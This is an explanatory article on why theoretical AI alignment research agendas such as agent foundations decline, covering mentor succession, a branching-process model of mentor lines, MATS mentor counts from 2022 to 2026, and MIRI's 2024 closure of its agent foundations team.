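# Alignment research agendas that decline for lack of mentors

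## What a research agenda needs in order to continue

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. The field has many research agendas. A research agenda is a set of linked problems that several people can work on for years, along with a view of why those problems matter and how to attack them. It is larger than a paper or a project, so researchers who solve one problem can find in it the next one to work on and a reason to care about it.

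Some alignment agendas have a hundred researchers or more. Others, most of them theoretical, depend on a few senior people, and the work may stop when those people leave or change subject without having trained anyone. Besides a shortage of mentors, agendas also end because money runs out or because the people in charge decide that the work will not produce useful results, and these causes are hard to tell apart from outside.

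A mentor is a researcher experienced enough in an agenda to choose problems for newcomers, judge their work and correct it. A successor is someone trained in an agenda who later leads work in it and mentors others. Most newcomers never become successors, even when they do good work. An agenda shrinks when its mentors leave faster than successors replace them.

### Agent foundations and the problem of trust

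Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, beliefs, decisions and trust are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It began as an organised agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that closed its agent foundations team in 2024. Most of the difficulty comes from the agent being part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and can hold all of it in mind, with a robot that is smaller than its surroundings and made of the same material. The standard theories of rational choice describe the player. The robot can also alter itself or build other agents, and those theories give little guidance on when it should.

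One question in the field is how an AI system that builds a more capable successor can know that the successor will pursue the same goals. It cannot check every future action in advance, because if it could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would hardly be more capable. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a driver who plans the route to a new city but not each step on arrival, and trusts their future self to work out the rest. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes the closely related "tiling" problem, where a property tiles if, once the old system and the new one both have it, no self-modification will remove it.

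The difficulty has a precise form. Let the first system act only on statements that it can prove in some formal theory, and let the new system do the same. To approve the new system without checking its actions one by one, the first must prove that whatever the theory proves is true. Write □P for "P is provable". The first system then needs to prove □P → P for every statement P. Löb's theorem stands in the way:

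□(□P → P) → □P

If a theory can prove that a proof of P would imply P, then it can already prove P. A theory that can prove all its own proofs are sound can therefore prove even an absurdity such as 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. The first system can safely prove that a weaker theory is sound, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

There are partial solutions to the problem of how an agent can justify activating a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two early constructions of an endless sequence of agents, in which each agent can justify activating the next and every agent's deductive power stays at or above a fixed level. The paper calls these constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant reported that results still covered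 only limited decision procedures, such as those of an agent that aims only to reach an acceptable threshold.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) both still raise the question in connection with AI systems that improve themselves, and both cite papers from 2013 and 2015 for the work on it. Such citations are weak evidence that an agenda is active, because a survey can cite a theorem long after the last person who could have set the next problem has left the field.

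### What a mentor passes on

Much of what a mentor teaches is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that are hard to write down and that people learn by working beside someone. In theoretical work, a good deal of this knowledge concerns which problems to work on. Anyone who understands the Löbian obstacle can invent variants of it by changing the logic, the agent, or the kind of proof, but many of these variants will be solvable and useless. *Research taste is the capacity to recognise what matters*, an essay that discusses doctoral supervision in health professions education, distinguishes asking "can this be done?" from asking "is this worth doing?" Papers can help a little with the second question. Demski and Garrabrant, for example, write that the field needs tiling results for more useful decision procedures and under weaker assumptions, but a student would usually ask a mentor which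 assumption to weaken first.

Students in an established branch of mathematics inherit its definitions, but researchers in agent foundations are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones for studying real-world agents (Altair, 2025, *Agent foundations*). In *About this wiki*, Altair adds that there are very few statements about the field that most of its researchers would accept without changes. Students therefore have no standard textbook, and one who starts from an unpromising definition can spend a long time proving correct theorems about it.

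Some correct results are empty, and a newcomer may not notice. The procrastination paradox is a well-known example from the trust problem. An agent must press a button at some point, but it trusts its future self to do it, so it need not press the button today. Tomorrow it reasons the same way. Each decision looks justified, but the agent never presses the button. Someone who had just proved that a chain of agents can trust one another indefinitely might think they had solved the Löbian obstacle, until a more experienced person asked whether the agents ever do anything. Demski warns in *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of his training stream, that someone with excellent mathematics but no philosophy might struggle to tell which assumptions and theorems are useful.

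Newcomers can learn some of this alone, but slowly. *My research process*, an essay on how researchers acquire this kind of judgment, argues that the speed of learning depends on feedback, that feedback on large choices such as which project to pursue comes very late, and that judgment formed in another field often transfers badly. Experimenters can at least use their results to correct their judgment. Altair reports never having felt the need for an experiment; the nearest equivalents are searching for earlier papers and checking ideas with other researchers. If that is typical, researchers in agent foundations rely on colleagues for some of the correction that researchers elsewhere get from data, and losing experienced colleagues does more damage than it would in a laboratory science.

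In a 2023 dialogue, *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argued that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over long periods and are mostly opaque to everyone else. This opacity makes their work hard to judge from outside. He also warned of false prophets, who claim such expertise but have nothing of value to show. Even a real expert can pass on a mistaken sense of what matters to the people they mentor.

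Attempts to record an agenda's tacit knowledge have had mixed results. Demski taught four mentees in spring 2025 and recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos that would explain the agenda. In the *Understanding Trust project update*, he admitted that he had been bad at that part of the work. However, two of the mentees became coauthors of a paper he had drafted the year before.

### How newcomers enter the field

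Many newcomers arrive through short programmes. MATS, the largest of those described here, is a fellowship of ten to twelve weeks that places people with alignment mentors, whom they usually meet for about an hour a week. Since late 2021 it has supported over 500 researchers with more than 100 mentors. PIBBSS runs a fellowship of about three months that pairs people at doctoral or postdoctoral level in other disciplines, from neuroscience to philosophy, with a mentor. It has had more than 73 alumni since 2022. AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme in which teams work on projects selected beforehand. Its project leads must put in at least ten hours a week but need not be senior. Other newcomers take a PhD with a sympathetic supervisor or live on an independent grant, which may not come with a mentor.

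These programmes depend on the mentors who are already there. MATS builds each stream around a research agenda that mentors and fellows share (*Summer 2026*), so an agenda with no available mentor has no stream to apply to. Programme length is also a limit. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that people who can bridge theory and experiment and start new lines of research ideally need 12 to 24 months of development, and that MATS then offered ten weeks with an optional four more months. The extensions have since grown. According to MATS, over 80% of fellows in the autumn 2026 round could expect 6 to 12 further months, which brings the longest stays just inside Kidd's range. MATS also reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, but an agenda's survival depends on how many of them mentor others, which this figure does not measure.

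Theoretical work has fewer university posts than experimental work on machine learning. Universities hire within disciplines, and Altair describes agent foundations as not quite mathematics and not quite science, which suggests why few departments would regard it as theirs. Matt MacDermott, another participant in the 2023 dialogue, knew of no introduction to the subject that looked legitimate enough for an academic to justify a project based on it. Because there are few posts, there are also few doctoral supervisors to provide the long apprenticeship that other theoretical subjects rely on.

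MacDermott also described a large pool of junior people who had read plenty about alignment but had no mentorship. He proposed reversing MATS by sending them as assistants to experienced researchers in neighbouring subjects such as information theory, in the hope that the two would find a connection together. Nora Ammann, who then led PIBBSS, liked the idea but had seen researchers become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose the link to AI risk. These are the impressions of people who run or use such programmes, and nobody in the dialogue gave numbers, but they suggest that applicants were easier to find than mentors in 2023.

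### Four causes and four questions

An agenda can end because nobody is left who can mentor. The founders may have died or retired, or they may never have trained anyone to their own level.

A research agenda can end for lack of money. Kidd wrote in 2024 that the main funders of technical AI safety had moved towards applied research, and that the large ones were turning away from agent foundations in particular.

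An agenda can also end because researchers, employers or funders judge it unlikely to produce useful results in time. A funder may think a theory is sound and still expect powerful AI to arrive before the theory is ready. A reader's comment under Altair's 2025 essay gives the usual case against agent foundations at length. The critic argued that most mathematics never finds a practical use and that people remember the elegant exceptions. The critic also saw no reason to trust a theory of agents about future AI models if it explains nothing about humans or present models. Another reader answered that Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments also began in reflection, and that research with a low success rate can be worth funding when the successes are that large. Such arguments end an agenda only when someone who controls a budget or leads a team accepts them.

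Finally, senior people may turn to other subjects. This differs from having no one able to mentor, because these people still have the ability. They are active, perhaps well funded, and could in principle return.

These causes reinforce one another. A funder who doubts an agenda stops paying, the mentor finds other work, newcomers lose their teacher, and the meager results that follow seem to confirm the doubt. The chain can also start with a mentor's departure and reach the funder last. Kidd, who gave PIBBSS $25,000 for basic research, said that he did not really know how to evaluate such work and preferred to defer to experts. When the experts who teach newcomers leave, a donor in that position also loses the people he relies on for advice.

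PIBBSS shows how easy it is to misjudge whether a change in funding or a judgment of merit came first. By 2024 it was asking theorists for closer contact with experiments, and Kidd worried that it was drifting into mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, where money was easier to find. But by Ammann's account, a judgment of merit came first. She said that after two years she had not been entirely happy with the concrete research outputs, and that her thinking had begun to change in the summer of 2023. She gave this account afterwards, and funders were moving in the same direction, so money may still have played some part.

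Four questions help to separate the causes in any particular case:

1. **Was anyone able and willing to mentor?** Someone may have the knowledge and prefer to do something else with it.
2. **Were there suitable applicants?** If there were none, more mentors would have made little difference.
3. **Was there money?** Both the mentor and the newcomers need an income, and a grant for one does not always cover the other.
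4. **Did those who decided give a judgment of the work's prospects?** A public statement from the time is the best evidence, although people do not always state all their reasons.

A shortage of mentors is the most convincing explanation for an agenda's decline when there were applicants and money, nobody able to teach was willing to, and no one in charge had already decided the work was unpromising. If that decision came before the mentors left, it more likely caused their departure. If the mentors left first and the agenda then stopped producing results, a negative judgment some years later may itself be a consequence of the shortage.

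## How a small number of mentors can end an agenda

Whether successors keep up with the mentors who leave depends on an agenda's replacement number, the average number of new mentors that each of its mentors produces over a career:

replacement number = years of mentoring × trainees a year × share who stay on the agenda × share of those who become mentors

Generations of mentors grow on average if each mentor trains a mean of more than one future mentor, and shrink if the mean is below one. In the second case, an agenda that draws nobody from outside will eventually run out of mentors.

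### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a mentor teaches for eight years and takes on two trainees a year, 16 people in all. Suppose also that 15% of them stay on the agenda and that half of those who stay become mentors. Then

8 × 2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 1.2

and ten mentors produce twelve. The margin is thin. If the share who stay drops to 10%, the replacement number falls to 0.8, although the difference is less than one person per mentor over eight years (1.6 people stay instead of 2.4). If mentors leave after four years and nothing else changes, it falls to 0.6, and ten mentors produce only six.

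An agenda whose mentors each produce an average of 0.8 new mentors can look healthy for a long time, because its mentors still have two trainees a year and the trainees still write papers. The shortfall appears only when the older mentors leave and fewer people replace them.

There is little evidence on the last factor, the share who become mentors. For *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked mentors what their fellows could achieve within a year if they wanted to. The mentors thought that 43 of 56 fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but that only 9 could found a new research organisation. Founding an organisation is not the same as mentoring, but both require choosing problems for other people, and by this measure most good trainees were not close to doing that.

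### Why a small agenda can vanish by chance

Even if mentors produce an average of 1.2 successors each, some produce none and others several, and this variation matters a great deal in a small agenda. The standard way to study it is a branching process, in which each mentor has a random number of successors, each successor does too, and so on. Mathematicians developed the idea in the nineteenth century to work out how surnames die out.

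Suppose that the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, with a mean of 1.2. Then 30% of mentors have no successor, 36% have one, 22% have two and 12% have three or more. Let q be the chance that the line that starts with one mentor eventually dies out. If the mentor has k successors, all k of their lines must die out as well, which has probability qᵏ. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

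q = Σ (e^(−1.2) × 1.2ᵏ / k!) × qᵏ = e^(1.2(q − 1))

The solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.69. An agenda with one mentor therefore has about a 69% chance of dying out, even though its mentors more than replace themselves on average. An agenda with three mentors dies out only if all three mentors' lines do, which has a chance of q³, or about 32%. With thirty mentors, the chance is about 1 in 80,000. So the smaller of two agendas with equally good problems and teachers can disappear even though nobody judged it to be worse. Someone who looked only at the surviving agendas could easily credit their survival to merit when it was due to luck.

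These are long-run figures, and alignment is a young field. A generation of mentors probably lasts ten years or more, since theorists take years to train and then teach for years. A single mentor's line has a 30% chance of dying out within one generation and a 43% chance within two. For three mentors, the chances are only 3% and 8%. Bad luck in training is therefore a plausible explanation for the recent end of an agenda that depended on one person, but a weak one if three people were teaching and their replacement number was 1.2. Early departures do far more damage than chance over such a period. If those three mentors leave after four years, lowering their replacement number to 0.6, the chance of dying out within two generations rises from 8% to 44%.

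The Poisson distribution also assumes that mentors are fairly alike, but some train far more people than others. According to MATS, Neel Nanda, who leads a stream on interpretability, has worked with about 60 fellows. Demski taught four people in spring 2025. A geometric distribution with the same mean of 1.2 allows for more variation. Under it, 45% of mentors have no successor and about 5% have five or more, compared with under 1% in the Poisson case. Average growth is the same, but the risk that the agenda ends is much higher.

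| Mentors at the start | Chance of dying out, Poisson | Chance of dying out, geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 83% |
| 3 | 32% | 58% |
| 30 | 1 in 80,000 | about 1 in 240 |

### Where the model fails

Both columns of the table treat mentors as independent. In practice, several may share an employer or a funder, and one decision can remove them all. The figures for thirty mentors are much too optimistic for an agenda in that position.

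Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. For example, it leaves out people who trained elsewhere and enter an agenda as mentors. If the replacement number is 0.8 and one outsider becomes a mentor in each generation, the average number of mentors settles at 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. The agenda can then last indefinitely, even though its own mentors never fully replace themselves. Adam Shai is an example of such an outsider. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Kidd praised the programme for helping Shai bring computational mechanics, a theory from physics of how processes store information, to the study of AI models. By the summer of 2025, MATS had confirmed Shai as a mentor for its winter 2026 programme.

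Written work can also revive an agenda that has no mentors left, although in the model such an agenda never recovers. A mathematician who reads an old paper on the Löbian obstacle can start working on it without having met anyone who worked on it before. How well this goes depends on how much of the agenda's tacit knowledge the papers contain.

Doubts about an agenda's merit can change all four factors. Mentors may stop sooner and have fewer trainees, and newcomers may be less likely to stay or to find a post from which they could mentor. A replacement number below 1 is therefore not enough to establish which cause came first. The number also changes as an agenda shrinks, because newcomers are less likely to stay in a subject with few colleagues and jobs.

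### What employers told MATS

The most recent general evidence that mentors are scarce comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS held in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke with funders, and with hiring managers and research leads at AI companies, nonprofit and for-profit safety organisations, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical research, and some were about governance.

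The interviewees described many talented junior people entering the field and too few senior people to supervise them. Even at organisations with funding, each senior researcher could mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring got worse. Organisations therefore hired very selectively, looking for people who needed little supervision and could set their own research direction. They trusted the word of a colleague who had worked with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This makes it hard for newcomers to get a job, because the people most likely to be hired have already had a mentor.

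Some larger organisations were an exception. They had available supervisors and clear capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them from adding posts.

Interviewees did not expect automation to ease the shortage. They found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they could recognise and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and produced work that others had to rewrite. Within two to five years, they expected less demand for juniors who carry out technical tasks and more for people with judgment about what to work on. If that happens, the fourth factor may suffer, because many people spend the years between finishing a programme and being ready to mentor in junior posts. An agenda that loses those posts loses future mentors even if its current ones stay.

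But the same forecasts could favour theorists. MATS sorts researchers into types, including "Iterators", who run experiments within an established agenda, and "Connectors", who start new ones. In late 2025, employers mostly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

These findings are a synthesis of impressions, not a measurement, as MATS states. One person conducted the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and for most of the findings it doesn't say how many interviewees agreed. It also trains junior researchers and was asking for donations when it published, which gives it some reason to see training as the field's main problem. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in its 2024 report had held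 up, the answer was that MATS had not specifically checked, though they seemed right in direction.

The interviews also describe employers rather than agendas. A general shortage of senior staff does not show that agent foundations is more affected than interpretability, or that the shortage has ended any agenda.

### More willing mentors than places

However, MATS has had more applications from mentors than it has accepted. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS planned to accept 80. It took 38 mentors and 77 fellows. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS ended up with 57 mentors and 98 fellows.

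MATS as a whole no longer seems to be short of willing mentors. It reported that it took all but about two of the people who offered to mentor in summer 2023, when it had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, or four fellows per mentor. In summer 2026 it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The 2026 ratio slightly exaggerates the supply, because researchers from several organisations now run a large joint stream and often supervise a fellow together.

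This can fit with what employers said a few months later, partly because the two kinds of mentoring differ. A MATS mentor needs about an hour a week for ten or twelve weeks, while the programme supplies housing, money, an office and staff who help manage the research. An employer needs someone who can supervise a new colleague for years. Many of the 87 may also have been people whom an employer would not regard as senior. MATS asked advisers to rate applicants out of ten and normally took those who scored at least seven, along with some who scored between five and seven and would diversify the research.

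Even short mentoring can take time from a mentor's own projects. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed MATS mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that time spent on an additional fellow would do so. MATS was also short of money that winter and could not admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. In the same report, it used "bottleneck" for both mentor time and funding for fellows.

A particular agenda can also be limited by a lack of qualified applicants. In summer 2023 one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the required standard, so more mentors would not have helped that stream.

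### Choosing newcomers to fit the mentors

MATS's selection process gives its mentors a large influence over which agendas receive any newcomers. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd wrote that MATS selects people "to fit established mentors' preferences" rather than for their original research ideas. He gave this as one reason why most of its fellows are Iterators and the programme is far from ideal for training Connectors.

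MATS first chooses mentors and then chooses fellows to suit them. The main reason, according to Rocket and colleagues, is that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Funding was another reason, because the amount funders gave depended partly on their enthusiasm for that round's mentors. MATS calls the arrangement a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose the specific project.

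Mentors have tested applicants in very different ways. For winter 2023–24, David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system and why they chose it. Nanda asked them to spend about ten hours on a small open problem. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors. Demanding tests like these favour people who have already learned something about the agenda, who may be more likely to stay on it. They disadvantage anyone whose interests match no current mentor.

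MATS applicants once had a partial way around this. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which helped to run MATS in its early days, let people apply to the winter 2022–23 round with a research proposal independent of any mentor, but warned that this route would probably be more selective (SERI, 2022).

Since then MATS has moved some of the choice away from individual mentors. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), summer 2026 was the first round in which the programme reviewed applications centrally instead of stream by stream. But the analysis uses mentors' ratings of fellows as the standard for judging whether the selection worked. For autumn 2026, MATS still let streams set further tests for applicants who passed the central review, so mentors' preferences continue to shape who gets in, but later in the process.

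Each mentor an agenda has at MATS brings it another set of newcomers who have already shown that they suit it. When an agenda's only mentor leaves, it immediately stops getting trainees from MATS, because the number of mentors multiplies the other factors in the formula.

### Agent foundations mentors at MATS, 2022 to 2026

MATS's announcements and reports show how many mentors agent foundations had in most MATS cohorts. SERI announced six mentors for summer 2022 (SERI, 2022) and 17 for the following winter. The table counts people whose main subject was agent foundations at the time. It includes John Wentworth, who studies how agents form abstractions, and Vivek Hebbar, whose research at MIRI was described by Kidd as "empirical agent foundations".

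| Cohort | All mentors | Agent foundations mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 6 | 1 (Wentworth) |
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 | 5 (Andrew Critch, Hebbar, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, Wentworth) |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 2 (Hebbar, Wentworth) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | 1 (Kosoy) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | at most 6 |
| Winter 2026 | 46 confirmed by summer 2025 | 0 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | at least 1 (Demski) |

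The early lists show the mentors the programme announced, some of whom may not have taken anyone. Rocket and colleagues give the winter 2023–24 total as 20 in one place and name 23 people in another. The winter 2026 list was provisional. Some of the classifications are open to argument, and theorists also teach outside MATS. Still, the lists show clearly enough that agent foundations did not grow with the programme, which went from six mentors to a hundred.

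The figure for winter 2024–25 is an upper limit because MATS counted agent foundations within a wider "agency" track, which also covered cooperation between AI systems, learning human values, and shard theory (the proposal that training gives an agent many context-dependent drives instead of one fixed goal). The track had 6 of the 38 mentors and 10 of the 77 fellows. Two years earlier, about ten of the 17 mentors fit the same definition.

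MATS fellows worked on their mentors' agendas. According to Kidd, 8% of the winter 2023–24 cohort (about five people) worked on agent foundations and 44% on interpretability. Kosoy, who runs the learning-theoretic agenda, was the only mentor listed on MATS's *Agent foundations* stream page.

Theoretical research as a whole has done better than agent foundations. According to MATS, its theory track for autumn 2026 had seven streams, and only Demski's was on agent foundations. Another applied singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical models such as neural networks. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, ran one on mathematical explanations of what networks do. The rest included work on provable defences for AI systems and on whether AI systems could have moral status.

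In summer 2023, theorists were missing from MATS mostly because they had stopped coming, not because MATS had turned them away. Critch, Kosoy and Soares were all absent from that cohort, and MATS had declined only about two offers to mentor, so it cannot have refused all three. Some theorists may have stayed away because they saw the programme moving in another direction. MATS described itself that year as mainly a programme for alignment research based on current machine learning, and said that funders' preferences had some influence on its choice of mentors.

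By winter 2024–25, selection had become a real limit on the number of mentors. Fifteen people applied to mentor in the agency track, and MATS accepted six (40%). It accepted 44% of applicants across all tracks and only 29% in interpretability, so agency applicants fared about as well as others. However, only one of the 12 advisers who rated applicants worked on agent foundations. Because MATS gave special attention to specialists' ratings when choosing mentors for neglected areas, that adviser's ratings could strongly affect who was chosen in this one. MATS added Gietelink Oldenziel to its advisers for the next round.

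None of the five agent foundations mentors from winter 2022–23 was on the winter 2026 list. Agent foundations had a stream again in summer 2026 because Demski offered one, but he had been publishing on the subject since before MATS existed, so his return gave newcomers an experienced mentor again without adding a successor.

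## MIRI closes its agent foundations team, 2013 to 2024

Before 2013 MIRI was mainly an outreach organisation. It ran a yearly conference on advanced AI and taught people to reason better, while its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did much of the technical research. By early 2013 it had handed the conference and the teaching to other organisations, and it then focused mainly on mathematics. MIRI (2013) expected mathematical problems to attract outsiders, because a mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy it without sharing MIRI's fears about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

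MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists five full-time staff at the end of that year, only one of them a researcher, Yudkowsky. In March 2014, MIRI's *Research Updates* announced four new researchers, two of them for "Friendly AI", as MIRI then called the subject. The name "agent foundations" comes from the research agenda that MIRI published that year.

By MIRI's account, much of the work then went well. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rates progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), alongside predictions by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. The area that included how an agent should reason about unproved mathematical statements scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Research on trusting a more capable successor scored 3 and then 4, although Soares had predicted 1 for 2016. Two other areas never scored above 2.

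Open Philanthropy, a large funder, arranged a review of five of MIRI's best results from 2015 and 2016, all in agent foundations. It then gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

### A second programme, begun in 2017

In 2017 MIRI's senior staff came to expect human-level AI sooner, partly because a program had beaten the best human players of Go without a new conceptual breakthrough. They still thought it quite possible that such AI would not exist by 2035. But the shorter timelines changed which research seemed likely to produce useful results in time, and MIRI began exploratory projects that it kept private. For agent foundations, Soares predicted fewer public results than in the two previous years, and only limited progress on trust.

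People often confuse the 2017 programme with agent foundations. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the 2017 programme as a search for new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than the training methods behind modern neural networks. Both aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He wrote that the new work was closely connected to the old, and that agent foundations remained a major focus.

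| | Agent foundations | The 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Mathematics and conceptual analysis | Building software to test ideas, much of it in the language Haskell |
| Newcomers wanted | Mathematicians with a close match in research taste | Good engineers and mathematicians from many backgrounds |
| Publication | Partly public | Almost entirely private |
| Fate at MIRI | Team left in June 2024 | No longer the leaders' main effort after 2020 |

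In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the second programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the work. They lost hope partly because progress seemed too slow for the time left before human-level AI. Some of the staff involved left MIRI, while others tried to rescue parts of the programme.

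In the same document, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, both theoretical research on agents, as its most interesting public work of 2020. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all of an agent's hypotheses. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. The 2020 statement is therefore poor evidence that agent foundations had failed, although MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other alignment proposals they had seen.

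In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan. They found several ideas worth some funding but none they wanted to commit the organisation to. According to MIRI (2024), yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI still hired for technical research in this period. Peter Barnett, for example, joined in December 2022 to work on alignment, but MIRI now lists him on the technical governance team it founded in February 2024.

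### The decision to close the team

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made some of its staff even more pessimistic about how much time was left, while the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

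MIRI did not say then that it would close the agent foundations team. It promised to keep investing in a range of research, but it was less hopeful that technical work would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and suggested that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks in support of regulation.

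The team, which included Garrabrant and Demski, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI wrote in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI capabilities advanced rapidly, they had grown more pessimistic that this type of work would produce "significant results within the relevant timeframes" and had turned to other priorities. MIRI praised the team's output and described the work as a real attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

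MIRI did not define the relevant timeframes, but a poll that most of its researchers answered in autumn 2023 gives some idea of them. Their median estimate of the time until human-level AI was nine years, and the mean was 14.6. The median was shorter than the time MIRI had already spent on agent foundations.

Before closing the team, senior leaders considered changing what it worked on or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, a nonprofit lends a project its legal status and administration while donors give money specifically for that project. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with a research group called AI Impacts. The newsletter does not explain why the leaders rejected these options, beyond stating that parting ways made the most sense to them.

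Lack of money does not explain the decision. In late 2024 MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, and it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. It planned to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. If the team had five members who each cost $200,000 a year (illustrative figures), keeping it would have added $1 million. At $7.5 million to $8 million a year, the reserves would still have covered about two years of spending, which was MIRI's own target.

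But MIRI had little to spare beyond that target. It was hiring for communications and governance, and did not know whether donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for the new work. Keeping the theorists might have meant fewer people for that work, which the leaders preferred. Cost is a weaker explanation for the rejection of fiscal sponsorship, since the team would have had its own funding.

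### Who MIRI trained

In 2013 MIRI planned to introduce outsiders to the subject through workshops, visiting fellowships and written descriptions of open problems. It held five workshops that year, each beginning with a day or two of tutorials. Thirty-five people participated, and another seven came only for a first day. MIRI also received 227 serious applications for future workshops. By the end of the year it had assessed 180 of them and found 60 applicants promising, 23 of whom had already attended a workshop.

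The workshops led to less independent research than MIRI had hoped. Nearly all the participants were under 30, and only three held faculty posts as assistant professor or above. MIRI also found that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could spend a long time on related questions that were of no value to the subject. The most original progress came from people who kept the purpose of the research in mind. This undercut part of the original plan, which relied on clear problem statements being enough for mathematicians who did not share MIRI's concerns.

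The tutorials reached about 35 people who did not already know the problems well. At least two of them, Soares and Demski, went on to lead research and mentor others. That is about 6%, close to the 7.5% implied by the worked example above, and at that rate a mentor has to train about 17 people to produce one successor. The 6% is a minimum, since others may have become mentors without MIRI recording it, but counting Soares as a successor in agent foundations is generous. He had prepared for his workshop by studying textbooks that MIRI recommended, and he became its executive director in June 2015. By 2018 he was researching mainly in the newer programme, and he was later one of the two leaders whose pessimism led to the team's closure.

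MIRI also helped run a summer fellowship of two to three weeks. For 2018, MIRI (2018) reported over 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. The 2018 programme was more mathematical and led to more continuing collaborations. That summer MIRI also took six interns for ten weeks, and much of their research was on the tiling problem. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), it had nine interns over the whole year, costing about $170,000. MIRI wanted to hire three of them and had made offers to two.

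CHAI (2018), an alignment research centre at Berkeley, listed two of the interns, Appel and Evan Hubinger, among the MIRI participants at a joint workshop that August. Appel then worked with Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, which was MIRI's title for some affiliated researchers. Hubinger joined MIRI's staff and by 2020 was mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu. He had become a mentor only two years after his internship, but mostly outside agent foundations, since he studied how to align AI systems built with current machine learning.

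MIRI published no count of how many fellows, interns and associates became mentors in agent foundations. Of the five agent foundations mentors MATS listed for winter 2022–23, at least three (Hebbar, Kosoy and Soares) worked at MIRI or had been affiliated with it. So MIRI supplied a large share of the few mentors the field had, although some may have learned the subject on their own.

From 2017, most of MIRI's growth was outside agent foundations. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers in 2018, after which one participant joined the staff full time and four took internships. Mathematicians interested in agent foundations could still enter through the summer fellowship and internships, which Soares recommended to them. But the new programme needed engineers, who were easier to hire. MIRI's research staff grew to about 20 by early 2020, but this growth helped succession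 in agent foundations much less than one might expect from its size.

### Research that MIRI kept private

In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication seemed likely to improve safety. MIRI feared that a better understanding of intelligence could help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to align it. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider the consequences of publishing each idea, and that explaining unfinished work took time from research.

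Soares compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations. He thought MIRI could likewise wait until its ideas were clearer before passing them on. But Maxwell was able to read what Faraday had written. If a group breaks up before anyone turns its private notes into a clear theory, outsiders have neither the theory nor the notes.

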